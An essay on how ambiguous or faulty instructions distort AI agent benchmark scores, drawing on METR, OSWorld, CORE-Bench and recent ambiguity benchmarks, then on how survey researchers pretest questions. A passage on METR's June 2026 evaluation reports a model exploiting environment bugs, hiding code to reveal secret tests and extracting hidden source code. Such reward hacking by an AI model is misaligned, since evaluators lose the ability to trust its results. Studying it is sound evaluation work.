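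In November 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on 170 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR's staff read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model. Some failures looked genuine, but others looked spurious because the task assumed tools or access that the agent did not have, or because the task's specification was ambiguous. When METR left out seven problematic tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.

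Leaving out 4% of the tasks raised the model's horizon by 28%. The model failed relatively few tasks in the suite, so each remaining failure strongly affected where the curve crossed 50%. METR considers the change small compared with the confidence interval, and it did not alter the conclusion that the model posed little risk. The comparison with GPT-5 was also unchanged, because GPT-5's horizon rose by the same 28%.

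Another calculation by METR suggests that the same seven tasks would matter more for a stronger agent. METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matches the best result any real agent achieved on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours on the full suite and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven tasks, an increase of 56%. METR acknowledges that taking the best result on every task makes this agent unrealistically lucky. But a larger effect for a stronger agent is what one would expect if faulty tasks make up a growing share of failures as agents improve.

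These figures do not isolate the effect of unclear instructions, because METR does not report how many of the seven tasks were ambiguous and how many relied on missing tools. METR also calls the procedure "highly biased" because it covered only failed runs.

Even the unadjusted horizons are rough. In a January 2026 note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

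### When an attempt counts as cheating

METR ran into a much bigger problem in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

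| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Its suite cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

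METR adds that the exact wording of task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. This is plausible, especially for forbidden strategies, because an agent that takes a shortcut the instructions don't clearly rule out may simply have read them differently from the evaluator. Unclear wording is a less likely explanation for METR's own examples. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer.

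METR did not test how wording affected GPT-5.6 Sol, so the three estimates show the effect of the scoring rule but not of the instructions. METR had tested different wordings in 2025, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints the results.

### Where reviewers draw the line

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed OSWorld, in which an agent does everyday jobs on a Linux computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. One reviewer went through all 361 tasks, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. Covering every task avoided the bias that comes from inspecting only those that models fail. They found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks.

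Some of these errors are in the grader. One instruction is to find rental cars available "from the 10th to the 11th" of next month, but the grader also requires both times to be noon. In another task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The sheet opens at 260%, and the grader accepts any lower zoom level, even 10%, which would make the cells unreadable.

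Other problems are in the instruction itself. One user wants a list of unseen films from the "IMDB Top 30 list", but the reviewers could not tell which list that was. Another user describes a web page that keeps opening at start-up and asks, "What should I do?" The grader checks whether the agent changed the settings, although on a plain reading the user is asking for advice.

Epoch AI treats milder ambiguity separately and does not put a number on it, which is reasonable because reviewers can disagree about how serious an ambiguity is. For example, an instruction for a slide presentation says to align the first textbox to the right on one slide, to the centre on the next and to the left on a third. "Align" could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. On two of the slides several boxes form a group, so "the first textbox" could mean the whole group or only the top box. One reviewer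 considered this fatally ambiguous. The other thought the best guess was to align the text in the top box, which was the reading scored as correct.

The reviewers noticed that when they disagreed, those more familiar with the usual standards for slides, images or code were less likely to find an instruction fatally ambiguous. The share of tasks an audit finds ambiguous therefore depends partly on who does the auditing. An expert may pass instructions that would confuse a less experienced person or model, and a reviewer with little experience may reject instructions that any professional would understand.

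Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity should affect no more than 28% of OSWorld tasks, because people passed 72% of them in the original study. This limit holds only if people fail every ambiguous task. The second reviewer guessed the scored reading of the slide task, and a study participant who did the same would pass it. The 28% is therefore a limit on the share of tasks people failed because of ambiguity, and the share of ambiguous tasks could be higher.

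OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its instructions and graders in July 2025 and have since changed another 10% of the instructions. Each correction probably makes the benchmark fairer, but unless someone reruns the older models, a higher score may reflect clearer instructions instead of a better model.

### Regrading CORE-Bench

The CORE-Bench case is the clearest example of how much of a low score can come from the test. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% at reproducing the benchmark's published papers, and a few days later 95%. Anthropic's guide attributes the rise to several repairs and a new scaffold together. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, separates their effects. Switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, without changing the tasks raised the score from 42% to 78%, about two thirds of the total rise. Correcting the grading of eight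 tasks and removing a ninth raised it to 95%.

The percentages match 35 of 45 tasks passed before the corrections and 42 of 44 after. Nine tasks can change the score this much because the benchmark is small.

As a precaution, the benchmark's makers ran every paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range based on the spread of their results. When a program gave the same number each time, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only in rounding. This is a grader fault, and finding it did not require changing the task's wording. Other tasks were underspecified, so the grader rejected answers based on valid interpretations. Kapoor does not report how many of the eight had each problem. The removed task relied on a dataset that was no longer online, which is a fault in the environment.

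When CORE-Bench was built, the best agents scored about 20%, and these problems were hard to see. According to Kapoor, many became apparent only when a strong agent solved tasks in correct but unanticipated ways. This suggests that testing before scoring begins may not find every fault. The developers had done their own trial runs, but these had not helped, perhaps because the developers already knew how they intended the tasks to be done. Outside testers might have tried some of the other approaches.

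The correction also made the leaderboard scores harder to compare. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, the official results page, only the top entry has a manually checked score (95.5%) beside its automatic one. Some of the other agents may have lost points to the same faults, so the page probably overstates the gap between the leader and the rest.

### From faulty tasks to lost points

The audits differ in how they chose tasks and in what they counted:

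| Audit | Tasks examined | Result | Instruction and grader faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, OpenAI, 2024 | 1,699, at random | 68.3% dropped | rated separately, with much overlap |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI, 2026 | 138 that o3 often failed | 59.4% faulty | described as faults in the tests |
| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI, 2026 | 286 flagged by a filter, of 731 | 200 or 249 broken | separate categories, 74% overlap between reviews |
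| METR's suite, METR, 2025 | tasks behind many failed runs | 7 tasks left out | not separated |
| OSWorld, Epoch AI | all 361 | about 10% with serious errors | milder ambiguity not counted |
| CORE-Bench, Kapoor, 2025 | tasks with disputed grades, of 45 | 8 regraded, 1 removed | not separated |

Averaging these percentages would be a mistake because a rate among tasks that a strong model fails will be much higher than a rate among all tasks, and "dropped", "broken" and "serious error" are different standards.

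A count of faulty tasks also doesn't show how many points agents lost because of the faults. For some grader faults, the loss is easy to find. If an agent submitted 96.12 and the grader required more decimals, a person can check the saved answer and correct the mark. The loss from a misread instruction is harder to determine. Suppose an agent moves a textbox when the grader required it to align the text. The saved work shows that the agent can move a textbox, but not whether it could have aligned the text, because it never tried. An auditor can accept the other reading, which changes what the task measures, or remove the task, which changes the mix of tasks, but neither shows what the agent would have done with a clear instruction.

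The audits also relied on hindsight. OpenAI's engineers had the tests and the original fix, the reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro could eventually read the models' attempts, and METR's staff started from failed runs. A person pretesting a new instruction may have none of this material, so the number of faults an audit finds does not show how many a pretest would have caught. To measure how much an unclear instruction affects an agent's score, someone has to rewrite the instruction and rerun the same agent with the same environment and grader.

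## Experiments that change only the instructions

Audits can only suggest how much unclear wording matters. If the agent, files, tools and grader stay the same and only the wording changes, any difference in the pass rate over enough runs comes from the wording.

Three groups published large experiments of this kind in 2026. All three started with clear instructions and removed information, which is easier than finding unclear instructions and repairing them. But the researchers chose what to remove, and they mostly chose details that mattered. Their results therefore show how much an agent's performance drops when an important detail is missing. Audits are still needed to measure how often real instructions lack such details.

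### Three ways of taking information away

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted details from tasks in three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of outside software services; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro. They kept only tasks that leading models could make progress on with the full instruction. For MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, every reference model had to pass the task at least once in three attempts. This filter should also have removed many of SWE-Bench Pro's broken tasks.

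A language model then split each instruction into details. It scored each detail for importance and for how easily an agent could guess it, using only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. The priority for deletion was importance × (1 − guessability). The name of an output file gets a priority of 1 because the agent can't guess it, while the name of an input file gets 0.5 because the agent can list the folder's contents. One task is to give a spreadsheet's header cells a sky blue background, and the instruction includes the exact colour code. If the colour and its code are deleted, the agent knows to change the background colour but not which colour to use.

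Pu and colleagues ran agents on the shortened instructions and sorted these variants by how the runs ended. A variant is outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded but the end states differed, and benign if every run reached the same correct result. They discarded variants in which the deletion produced a different but clear task. For example, if the deletion turns a request for all users aged 18 to 34 into a request for all users, an agent that lists everyone has not misunderstood the instruction. The final set has 285 variants.

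*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has seven versions of each of 48 tasks adapted from Terminal-Bench and Harness-Bench, a benchmark for comparing scaffolds. One version is complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (which sources and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not open or do) is either ambiguous or missing. In the complete version of one task, the agent is told to report the number of lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it is told to "pick a suitable summary" of the file, and in the version with a missing goal, the instructions name the file without saying what to do with it. The grader checks for the line count in every version. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four scaffolds, for 20,160 runs in all.

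In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches from a code repository. Each family has 32 wordings, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of precision about its target, and two levels of potential damage. At the least precise level, the target is something like "the old one", which fits several objects. A program compares the system before and after each run to check whether the agent changed the right object and nothing else.

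### How far success falls

In LHAW, a task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. These are the averages across models:

| Benchmark | Variants | Full instruction | Details deleted | Details deleted, agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 100 | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 85 | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The size of each fall depends heavily on how the researchers built the set. They chose the variants so that half of those from MCP-Atlas would be outcome-critical, compared with 31% of those from SWE-Bench Pro. That choice by itself would produce a larger fall on MCP-Atlas.

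The sorting also makes some of the results circular. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 passed 0% of the outcome-critical variants and 100% of both the divergent and the benign ones, which suggests that the variants were sorted using its own runs. It did better on the divergent variants than with the full instructions (84%), presumably because a variant could enter that group only if a run had succeeded. The other models' results give a fairer picture. On the 31 outcome-critical variants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45%, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. Evidently, some models can guess a missing detail, find it in the code or remember it from training when another model cannot.

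AM-Bench does no such sorting. It reports separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it kept to the constraints, and success requires both.

| Version of the instruction | Finished | Kept to constraints | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
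| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Dividing by the 76.5% for complete instructions gives a rough estimate of q, the chance that the agent chooses the scored reading. q is about a third when the goal is ambiguous and about a sixth when it is missing.

The 0% in the last row is mostly a result of how the grader scores agents. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete instruction forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The grader then fails every agent that follows this misleading instruction. Huang and colleagues also reworded the tool descriptions. One description in the complete version warns that a tool exposes protected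 credentials and is not needed, while its replacement presents the tool as a way to get the validation packet for the task.

Missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in all three parts of AM-Bench. Pu and colleagues found the reverse when they compared ways of removing details from TheAgentCompany tasks. Gemini 3 Flash passed 30% of the variants with a detail deleted and 19% of those where a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced it. They suggest that an agent may notice a missing detail, whereas a vague phrase leads it to make an assumption and continue. The two experiments probably made their instructions ambiguous in different ways, since an ambiguous version in AM-Bench often leaves a few possible readings, while "the file" may give no clue to which file is meant.

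AM-Bench also suggests that running an agent several times and looking for mixed results is not a reliable way to spot unclear instructions. Mixed results were a weak sign of an ambiguous goal and almost no sign of a missing one. With complete instructions, 18% of the combinations of task, model and scaffold had both passes and failures in three runs. The figure was 29% with ambiguous goals but only 20% with missing goals, because most combinations then failed all three runs.

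In UnderSpecBench, how precisely the instruction named the target mattered most. When agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time if the target was named exactly, and 9% of the time at the vaguest level. Agents also acted somewhat less often when the target was vague, and success over all runs fell from roughly 48% to 5%. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, with success among acting runs falling from 51% to 29%. Wording that pointed to greater potential damage made almost no difference (42% and 43%).

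### Which models lose most

With AM-Bench's complete instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds in 84% of runs, averaged over the four scaffolds, and GLM-5.3 in 69%. Averaged over the six unclear versions of the instructions, GLM-5.3 does better, with 24% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 17%.

DeepSeek V4 Flash is two points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the complete instructions (82%) and eight points ahead on the unclear ones (25%). DeepSeek V4 Flash would rank first on a benchmark that mixed the two kinds of task if more than about 19% of the instructions were this unclear. OpenAI judged more than that share of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks broken, though not all of those had unclear instructions.

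The scaffold matters too, and changing it can help one model while hurting another. When Huang and colleagues moved DeepSeek V4 Pro from the scaffold OpenClaw to NullClaw, its success on unclear instructions rose from 18% to 26%. The same change lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 24% to 16%. A model's apparent skill with vague requests therefore depends partly on the combination of model and scaffold.

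A simple pass rate can also favor reckless models. In UnderSpecBench, DeepSeek V4 acted in 83% of runs, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in about 48%. DeepSeek V4 had the highest rate of safe success (37%, against 20–21% for Haiku), so it would rank first on a leaderboard that showed only successes. But it also changed the wrong thing, or more than it should have, in 46% of runs, against 27–28% for Haiku.

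### When the agent may ask

Pu and colleagues repeated their runs with a tool that let agents ask questions of a simulated user, which was a language model given the original instruction. Survey researchers have tested this idea with interviewers. The simulated user answered questions about the deleted details and otherwise told the agent to use its judgment. Success rose on all three benchmarks but on average stayed below what agents achieved with full instructions.

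Letting models ask questions changed their ranking on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5.2 by 79% to 69% when neither had permission to ask. When permitted, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and reached 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question.

How many questions an agent asks depends on what the evaluator tells it about the user. In 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Its gain in partial progress was also smaller in the second case, at 17 percentage points instead of 26. Giving an agent a way to ask questions therefore adds another instruction that can affect the score.

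In UnderSpecBench, a run ended when the agent asked a question. Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs in one scaffold and 45% in another, while DeepSeek V4 asked in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own scaffold as in OpenCode, an independent one. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking questions causes the difference. Agents asked more as the target became vaguer, but not as the potential damage grew. Ji and colleagues explain that when the target is missing, the agent has an obvious question to ask, such as which branch to delete.

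An agent that has no reason to suspect a requirement will not ask about it. In AM-Bench, agents asked for information in 32% of the runs with a missing goal but in only 5% of those with missing constraints. Their questions went unanswered, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked with that agent's average result under the complete instruction. On this estimate, success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% with a missing goal, but only from 0% to 3.2% with missing constraints. The estimate may be too high, because it assumes that the reply restores all the missing information. Agents would probably also fail to ask about the function name `get_annotation` in pylint-4551.

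### Removing a hint and removing the goal

Shortening an instruction can remove help with the task without making it less clear what the grader wants. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had models produce reports, spreadsheets, slides and other work set by professionals from 44 occupations. Other experts compared each result with a human professional's without being told which was which. In a side experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, and the experts judged GPT-5's work to be worse. The cuts removed guidance on where in the files to find the data, how to approach the problem, and how to format the result. Working out an approach is arguably part of the job, whereas a formatting preference left out of the request is an unstated requirement. Because the experiment removed all of this guidance together, it doesn't show how much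 each omission lowered the quality of the work.

By contrast, *From Simple to Impossible* (Lovin and Wallsten, 2025), a study from the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, concludes that the complexity of a task greatly affects whether agents succeed, while the specificity of its instructions has very little effect. Six models used a web browser to fetch data on broadband coverage in Iowa from a government website. One instruction told the agent to click the "Download" button and get the most recent fibre data, and another requested the same data without mentioning the button. The agents succeeded in 52% of 150 runs with the hint and 46% of 150 runs without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.214). No run succeeded when the task required data from several years or also required some analysis.

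A standard calculation that allows for differences between models suggests that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 13 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 3.

The detailed outcomes nevertheless support Lovin and Wallsten on this narrow comparison. In many of the runs that they did not count as complete successes, the agent fetched the right file and then downloaded it again or opened it. If those runs count, the agents got the right file about 81% of the time with the hint about the button and 88% without it, so leaving the hint out did no visible harm.

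But the button was a hint about how to do the job, and both instructions identify the same file. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, calls an instruction "detailed" if it lists the steps and "standard" if it gives the whole goal but leaves the steps to the agent. An instruction is "incomplete" if it omits some of the user's requirements and "ambiguous" if it omits the main one. Lovin and Wallsten compared a detailed instruction with a standard one, while LHAW, AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench mostly removed part of the goal or the information needed to reach it.

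Lovin and Wallsten may have counted an ambiguity in their harder tasks as complexity. One instruction was to "download all the fiber data for Iowa". They meant every release since the map began, but a reader could take it to mean all of the current data, and most runs fetched only the latest release. Another instruction was to find how many locations had gained fibre each year between December 2022 and December 2024. None of those runs finished the analysis, but in about 55% of them the agents downloaded data for all three years. Naming the years seems to have helped a lot. The comparison isn't clean, since the two tasks differ in other ways, but Lovin and Wallsten acknowledge that the first instruction could have been clearer. They also report that a person needed only 55 seconds to download everything, but that person was one of the authors and already knew what the instruction meant.

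### People given the same gaps

None of these experiments gave the shortened instructions to people, but an earlier experiment, from 2022, gave people shortened instructions for much simpler tasks. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues asked paid participants and language models to label sentences X or Y. (Their benchmark is also called AmbiBench but is unrelated to the one for phone agents.) Each sentence had two features that could decide the label. In "The duck is in the canyon", for example, the rule might concern the animal or the outdoor location. Participants and models saw two labelled examples that fitted both rules, along with an instruction that either named the relevant feature or left it out.

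People and the better models were right about half the time when the instruction didn't name the feature, as one would expect from guessing. When it did, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and the best models came close.

In one exception, the hidden rule was whether the sentence contained a negation, and people got every answer right without being told the rule, while the models did no better than guessing. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people. A human tester could therefore supply a missing detail without noticing that the instruction lacks it. However, when the researchers gave no instruction and revealed the correct label after each of up to 20 examples, the best model worked out the rule faster than people did. The models dated from 2022 and the sentences were made from templates, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

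### Should a test contain vague requests?

Users seldom write instructions as complete as those of a good benchmark. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* describes a Microsoft study that rewrote SWE-bench tasks as the informal messages developers type to a coding assistant. The Microsoft researchers concluded that existing benchmarks overestimate agents' abilities by more than 50%. Someone who thinks a test should measure ability alone could instead take this as evidence that the rewritten tasks were underspecified.

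In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, Jonathan Gabor argues for leaving some requirements out of task instructions on purpose. Gabor asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of git, the program that tracks changes to code. The result passed some simple tests but let users commit and modify files outside the project's folder, which is dangerous. The instructions had not mentioned this. GPT-5.2-Codex, a stronger model, still left the hole open in 75% of runs. Gabor, who audits benchmarks, would call a test for it too strict, because it penalises the agent for something nobody asked for. But if the task's author adds every such requirement to the instructions, the task only measures whether the agent can follow a list, while a useful programmer thinks of these things unprompted.

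The opposite view is that a grader measures luck if it accepts only one interpretation of a task and the instructions don't say which. In one of Sun and colleagues' phone tasks, the agent reads only "Order a hamburger meal", but the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. An agent that cannot ask the user has no way to work this out, however capable it is. AutoGLM and MobileAgentV2, two of the agents that could not ask, completed none of the tasks that were this vague.

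These examples differ in whether competent people would fill the gap in the same way. Nobody would expect ten people to order the same meal, but ten programmers might well all keep git inside its folder. In that case, a careful reader would infer the requirement, which earns a 2 on Aggarwal and Hu's scale. But a reader of Gabor's post objects that a reasonable developer might leave this protection out of a first version, especially without knowing what the program was for. Trying Aggarwal and Hu's thought experiment on real developers could settle the matter. Gabor's test is fair if nearly all of them include the protection, but if half leave it out, the test measures the ability to guess what Gabor wanted.

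### A way to ask, a wider grader and a separate score

Evaluators can keep vague requests in a benchmark by marking them as intentional. They then either let the agent ask clarifying questions or have the grader accept every reasonable reading, and they report the results separately from those on clear tasks. This seems right in principle, and parts of it already exist, but neither option suits every gap in the instructions.

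Letting the agent ask works best when the gap is obvious, as with the meal or the branch to delete. It does little for requirements that nobody would suspect, such as the missing constraints in AM-Bench. It also rewards agents that ask about everything unless questions are penalized, so Pu and colleagues report the gain per question. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and tied for the largest total gain, but it gained less from each question than any other model.

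A grader that accepts more readings suits open-ended work, where an expert can judge whether a result meets the request as written. Someone still has to decide which readings are reasonable, and experts disagree: in GDPval, pairs of experts agreed on which of two pieces of work was better only 71% of the time. For destructive actions, the grader should not accept every reading. If "the old one" could mean any of four branches, an agent that deletes one of them should fail, even though the deletion fits the words, and an agent that asks which branch to delete should pass. UnderSpecBench records such questions separately but does not count them as successes. It acknowledges that the single safe action it expects may sometimes exclude a defensible alternative.

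To score an agent's capability separately from its handling of vague instructions, an evaluator needs a clear version of every vague task. Otherwise, a low score on the vague tasks could mean that the agent handles vagueness badly or that it could not have done the work even with clear instructions. AM-Bench solves this problem by pairing complete and unclear versions, but this takes up to seven times as many runs. An evaluator with less money could write one vague version of each task in a random sample, then report the success rate on the clear versions and the drop on the vague ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's 84% would then measure what it can do when it knows what the user wants, and its 17% would not lower that figure.

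These experiments assume that the version meant to be clear is in fact clear. In LHAW, agents had already passed most of the original tasks, which is some evidence that the original instructions were clear. A new benchmark has no such record, so its developers need to check whether other people understand the instructions as intended.

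## How survey researchers pretest questions

Survey researchers have pretested questions since the 1930s. Presser and colleagues cite a 1940 report that two early American polls, Gallup's and the one run for *Fortune* magazine, tried out their questions to avoid wording the public would not understand. Traditionally, researchers ran a small trial of the survey and asked the interviewers what had gone wrong. In the 1980s, survey researchers and psychologists developed cognitive interviewing, which looks at how people arrive at their answers.

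### Four stages of answering

The four steps of answering described earlier are called comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response, and come from a model that Roger Tourangeau published in 1984. Willis (1999), in *Cognitive Interviewing: A "How To" Guide*, adds that people may recall events one at a time or estimate, and that judgement includes deciding how much effort to make and whether to tell the truth.

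Problems at the later stages are often noticeable. People who can't remember may say so, and people whose answer fits none of the options may ask which one to pick. But people who misunderstand a question may still answer it without difficulty, as with the two mothers, only one of whom counted a son away at university.

Willis gives a similar example from a health survey, which asked how long a person had used a cane or wheelchair. Someone who had used a cane on and off since 1960 could reasonably answer 30 years, counting from the first use, or 10, adding up the periods of actual use. The interviewers had to ask the survey's sponsor which meaning it wanted, and then changed the question to ask how long ago the person first used the device.

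Conrad, Blair and Tracy, in *Verbal Reports Are Data!*, treat a survey question as an instruction to carry out a mental task. A person can misunderstand the task, understand it but be unable to do it, or do it and find that the result fits none of the options. The remedies are, respectively, clearer wording, an easier task and better options. But a person who misunderstands a question may attempt something far harder than the researcher intended and complain that it is difficult. The researcher should then clarify the question, since the intended task may already be easy enough.

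### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud interview, the interviewer reads out a question and the respondent says whatever comes to mind while answering it. Most people need practice, so Willis suggests first having them picture their home and count its windows while saying what they see and think. The interviewer then reads the questions and otherwise says very little. If the respondent falls silent, the interviewer says "tell me what you're thinking" and waits.

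Willis illustrates the result with a question about how many times the respondent has talked to a doctor in the last 12 months. The respondent counts a yearly check-up and a couple of visits to specialists, but supposes that conversations with a neighbour who is a doctor don't count. The respondent is unsure whether to include taking the children to the paediatrician or seeing a chiropractor, and can't give a number, mostly because it isn't clear what the interviewer wants. Without the running commentary, the researcher would see only a missing answer or a guess.

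The method's rules come from the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. In their theory, people can report what is in working memory, the small set of things they currently have in mind. Interviewers should therefore ask respondents to report their thoughts, not to explain or evaluate them. Conrad and colleagues give the example of being lost in Paris. You could describe spotting the Eiffel Tower, finding it on the map and planning a route to the Louvre, but you probably couldn't describe how you recognised the tower. If pressed to explain, you might well give an account that had little to do with how you recognised it.

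Ericsson and Simon argue that, under these rules and on mainly verbal tasks, thinking aloud may slow people down but does not change how they think. However, Conrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which it made people less accurate at mental arithmetic and more accurate at a gambling task. In another experiment, people who wrote down their reasons before rating brands of strawberry jam agreed much less with expert tasters than people who only gave a rating. Ericsson and Simon's rules forbid asking for reasons, so the jam result supports their distinction at least as much as it counts against thinking aloud.

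A respondent who reports no problem may still have misread the question. Someone who already knows that she has never had an allergic reaction to a medicine will answer at once and have nothing to report. A misreading can come to mind just as quickly, and a respondent who thinks of only one meaning will not mention choosing between two. The interviewer may notice the misreading anyway from the respondent's reasoning. For example, a cane user who works out that 1960 was about 30 years ago has revealed which reading they took, even if they never noticed the other.

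The method also has practical drawbacks. Many people simply answer the question despite the training, and others wander off the subject, so an interviewer gets through fewer questions in an hour. Having to talk about each answer may also make respondents think harder about it than they would in an ordinary survey.

### Verbal probing

By the late 1990s many researchers preferred verbal probing, in which the respondent answers the question and the interviewer then asks about the answer. Willis gives these sample wordings:

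| Purpose | Probe |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Can you repeat the question I just asked in your own words?" |
| Meaning of a term | "What does the term 'outpatient' mean to you?" |
| Confidence | "How sure are you that your health insurance covers drug and alcohol treatment?" |
| General | "How did you arrive at that answer?" |

The research team writes scripted probes beforehand, usually for terms it suspects will cause problems, and every interviewer uses them. Interviewers think up spontaneous probes during the conversation. Scripted probes help inexperienced interviewers and make interviews easier to compare, but they can't cover problems the team didn't foresee. Willis recommends using both kinds.

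A probe can itself be leading. If the interviewer asks whether the respondent thought the question was just about physicians, the respondent may agree out of politeness. Willis would instead offer all the reasonable possibilities by asking whether the question seemed to be only about physicians or about any type of health professional.

Interviewers can probe after each answer or wait until the end. Probing straight away catches the thought while it is fresh, but interrupts the survey. If the interviewer waits, the respondent may forget the thought and make up an explanation. Willis still recommends waiting when the researcher wants to know whether people can complete a form unaided, or when a late draft needs a realistic trial. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe the three-step test interview as a compromise for written questionnaires. The respondent first fills in the form while thinking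 aloud, and the interviewer only observes. The interviewer then asks about gaps in what they saw and heard. Finally, the interviewer asks about the respondent's experiences and opinions of the form.

An interview should last about an hour, or at least three hours with preparation and write-up. Willis advises interviewers to explain that they are testing the questions, not the person, and that they did not write the questions and won't mind criticism. People who normally conduct surveys are good at rewording a bad question until it gets a usable answer, but they have to unlearn this habit for a pretest because it hides the question's fault.

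### A question about strenuous work

One of Willis's examples comes from the National Center for Health Statistics, the US agency that conducts the National Health Interview Survey. A draft question asked workers how much time they spent during a typical work day on strenuous activities such as lifting, pushing or pulling. A card listed four answers: none, less than 1 hour, 1–4 hours, and 4 hours or more.

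After each answer, the interviewer asked what kind of work the person did, what a typical day was like and how they had arrived at the number of hours. People who had chosen 1–4 hours often turned out to be office workers who did little or no heavy work. Willis attributed this to the judgement stage, because the question seemed to imply that respondents did some strenuous activity, and answering "none" made a person look inactive.

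The revised version begins with a yes-or-no question about whether the job requires "repeated strenuous physical activities such as lifting, pushing, or pulling heavy objects." Only people who say yes have to estimate the time they spend on these activities. This makes it easier for people to report that they do no heavy work.

If the diagnosis was right, people should report less activity when the yes-or-no question comes first. Willis and Susan Schechter tested this in three field studies, conducted at home, by telephone and in a clinic, with between 78 and almost 1,000 respondents each. The answers shifted as predicted. The experiments covered five questions in all, and Conrad and Blair report in *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews* that the predictions held for four and partly for the fifth.

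Lower figures do not prove Willis's explanation, because the printed revision also added the words "require", "repeated" and "heavy objects". An office worker who had counted carrying folders would now answer no under the narrower definition, whether or not they minded looking inactive. In that case the draft also had a comprehension problem. Either way, the interviews exposed a fault that the answers alone did not show. The National Health Interview Survey has used almost the same wording as the revision, according to the data archive IPUMS NHIS.

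### Pilot tests, behaviour coding and expert review

A pilot test is a small trial run of the whole survey. Interviewers contact ordinary respondents, use the draft questionnaire and follow the planned procedures. The researchers then debrief the interviewers in a group discussion or have them rate each question on a form. Interviewers might report on the form whether they had trouble reading the question as written and whether respondents understood the words.

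The U.S. Census Bureau's *Appendix A2*, a guide to testing methods, explains why debriefing interviewers is not enough. When interviewers report a problem, it is often unclear whether it affected one respondent or many, and they may simply dislike the question. Experienced interviewers also reword bad questions without realising it. Researchers can also debrief respondents by adding questions at the end about what they included in their answers. But researchers need a good idea of what might have gone wrong before they can write those questions.

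Even a large pilot test can also yield few answers to some questions. Willis found that in one pretest of 300 households, fewer than 12 people reached an important section on canes, wheelchairs and similar devices. For cognitive interviews, researchers can recruit people who use such devices, so a much smaller study may test that section more thoroughly.

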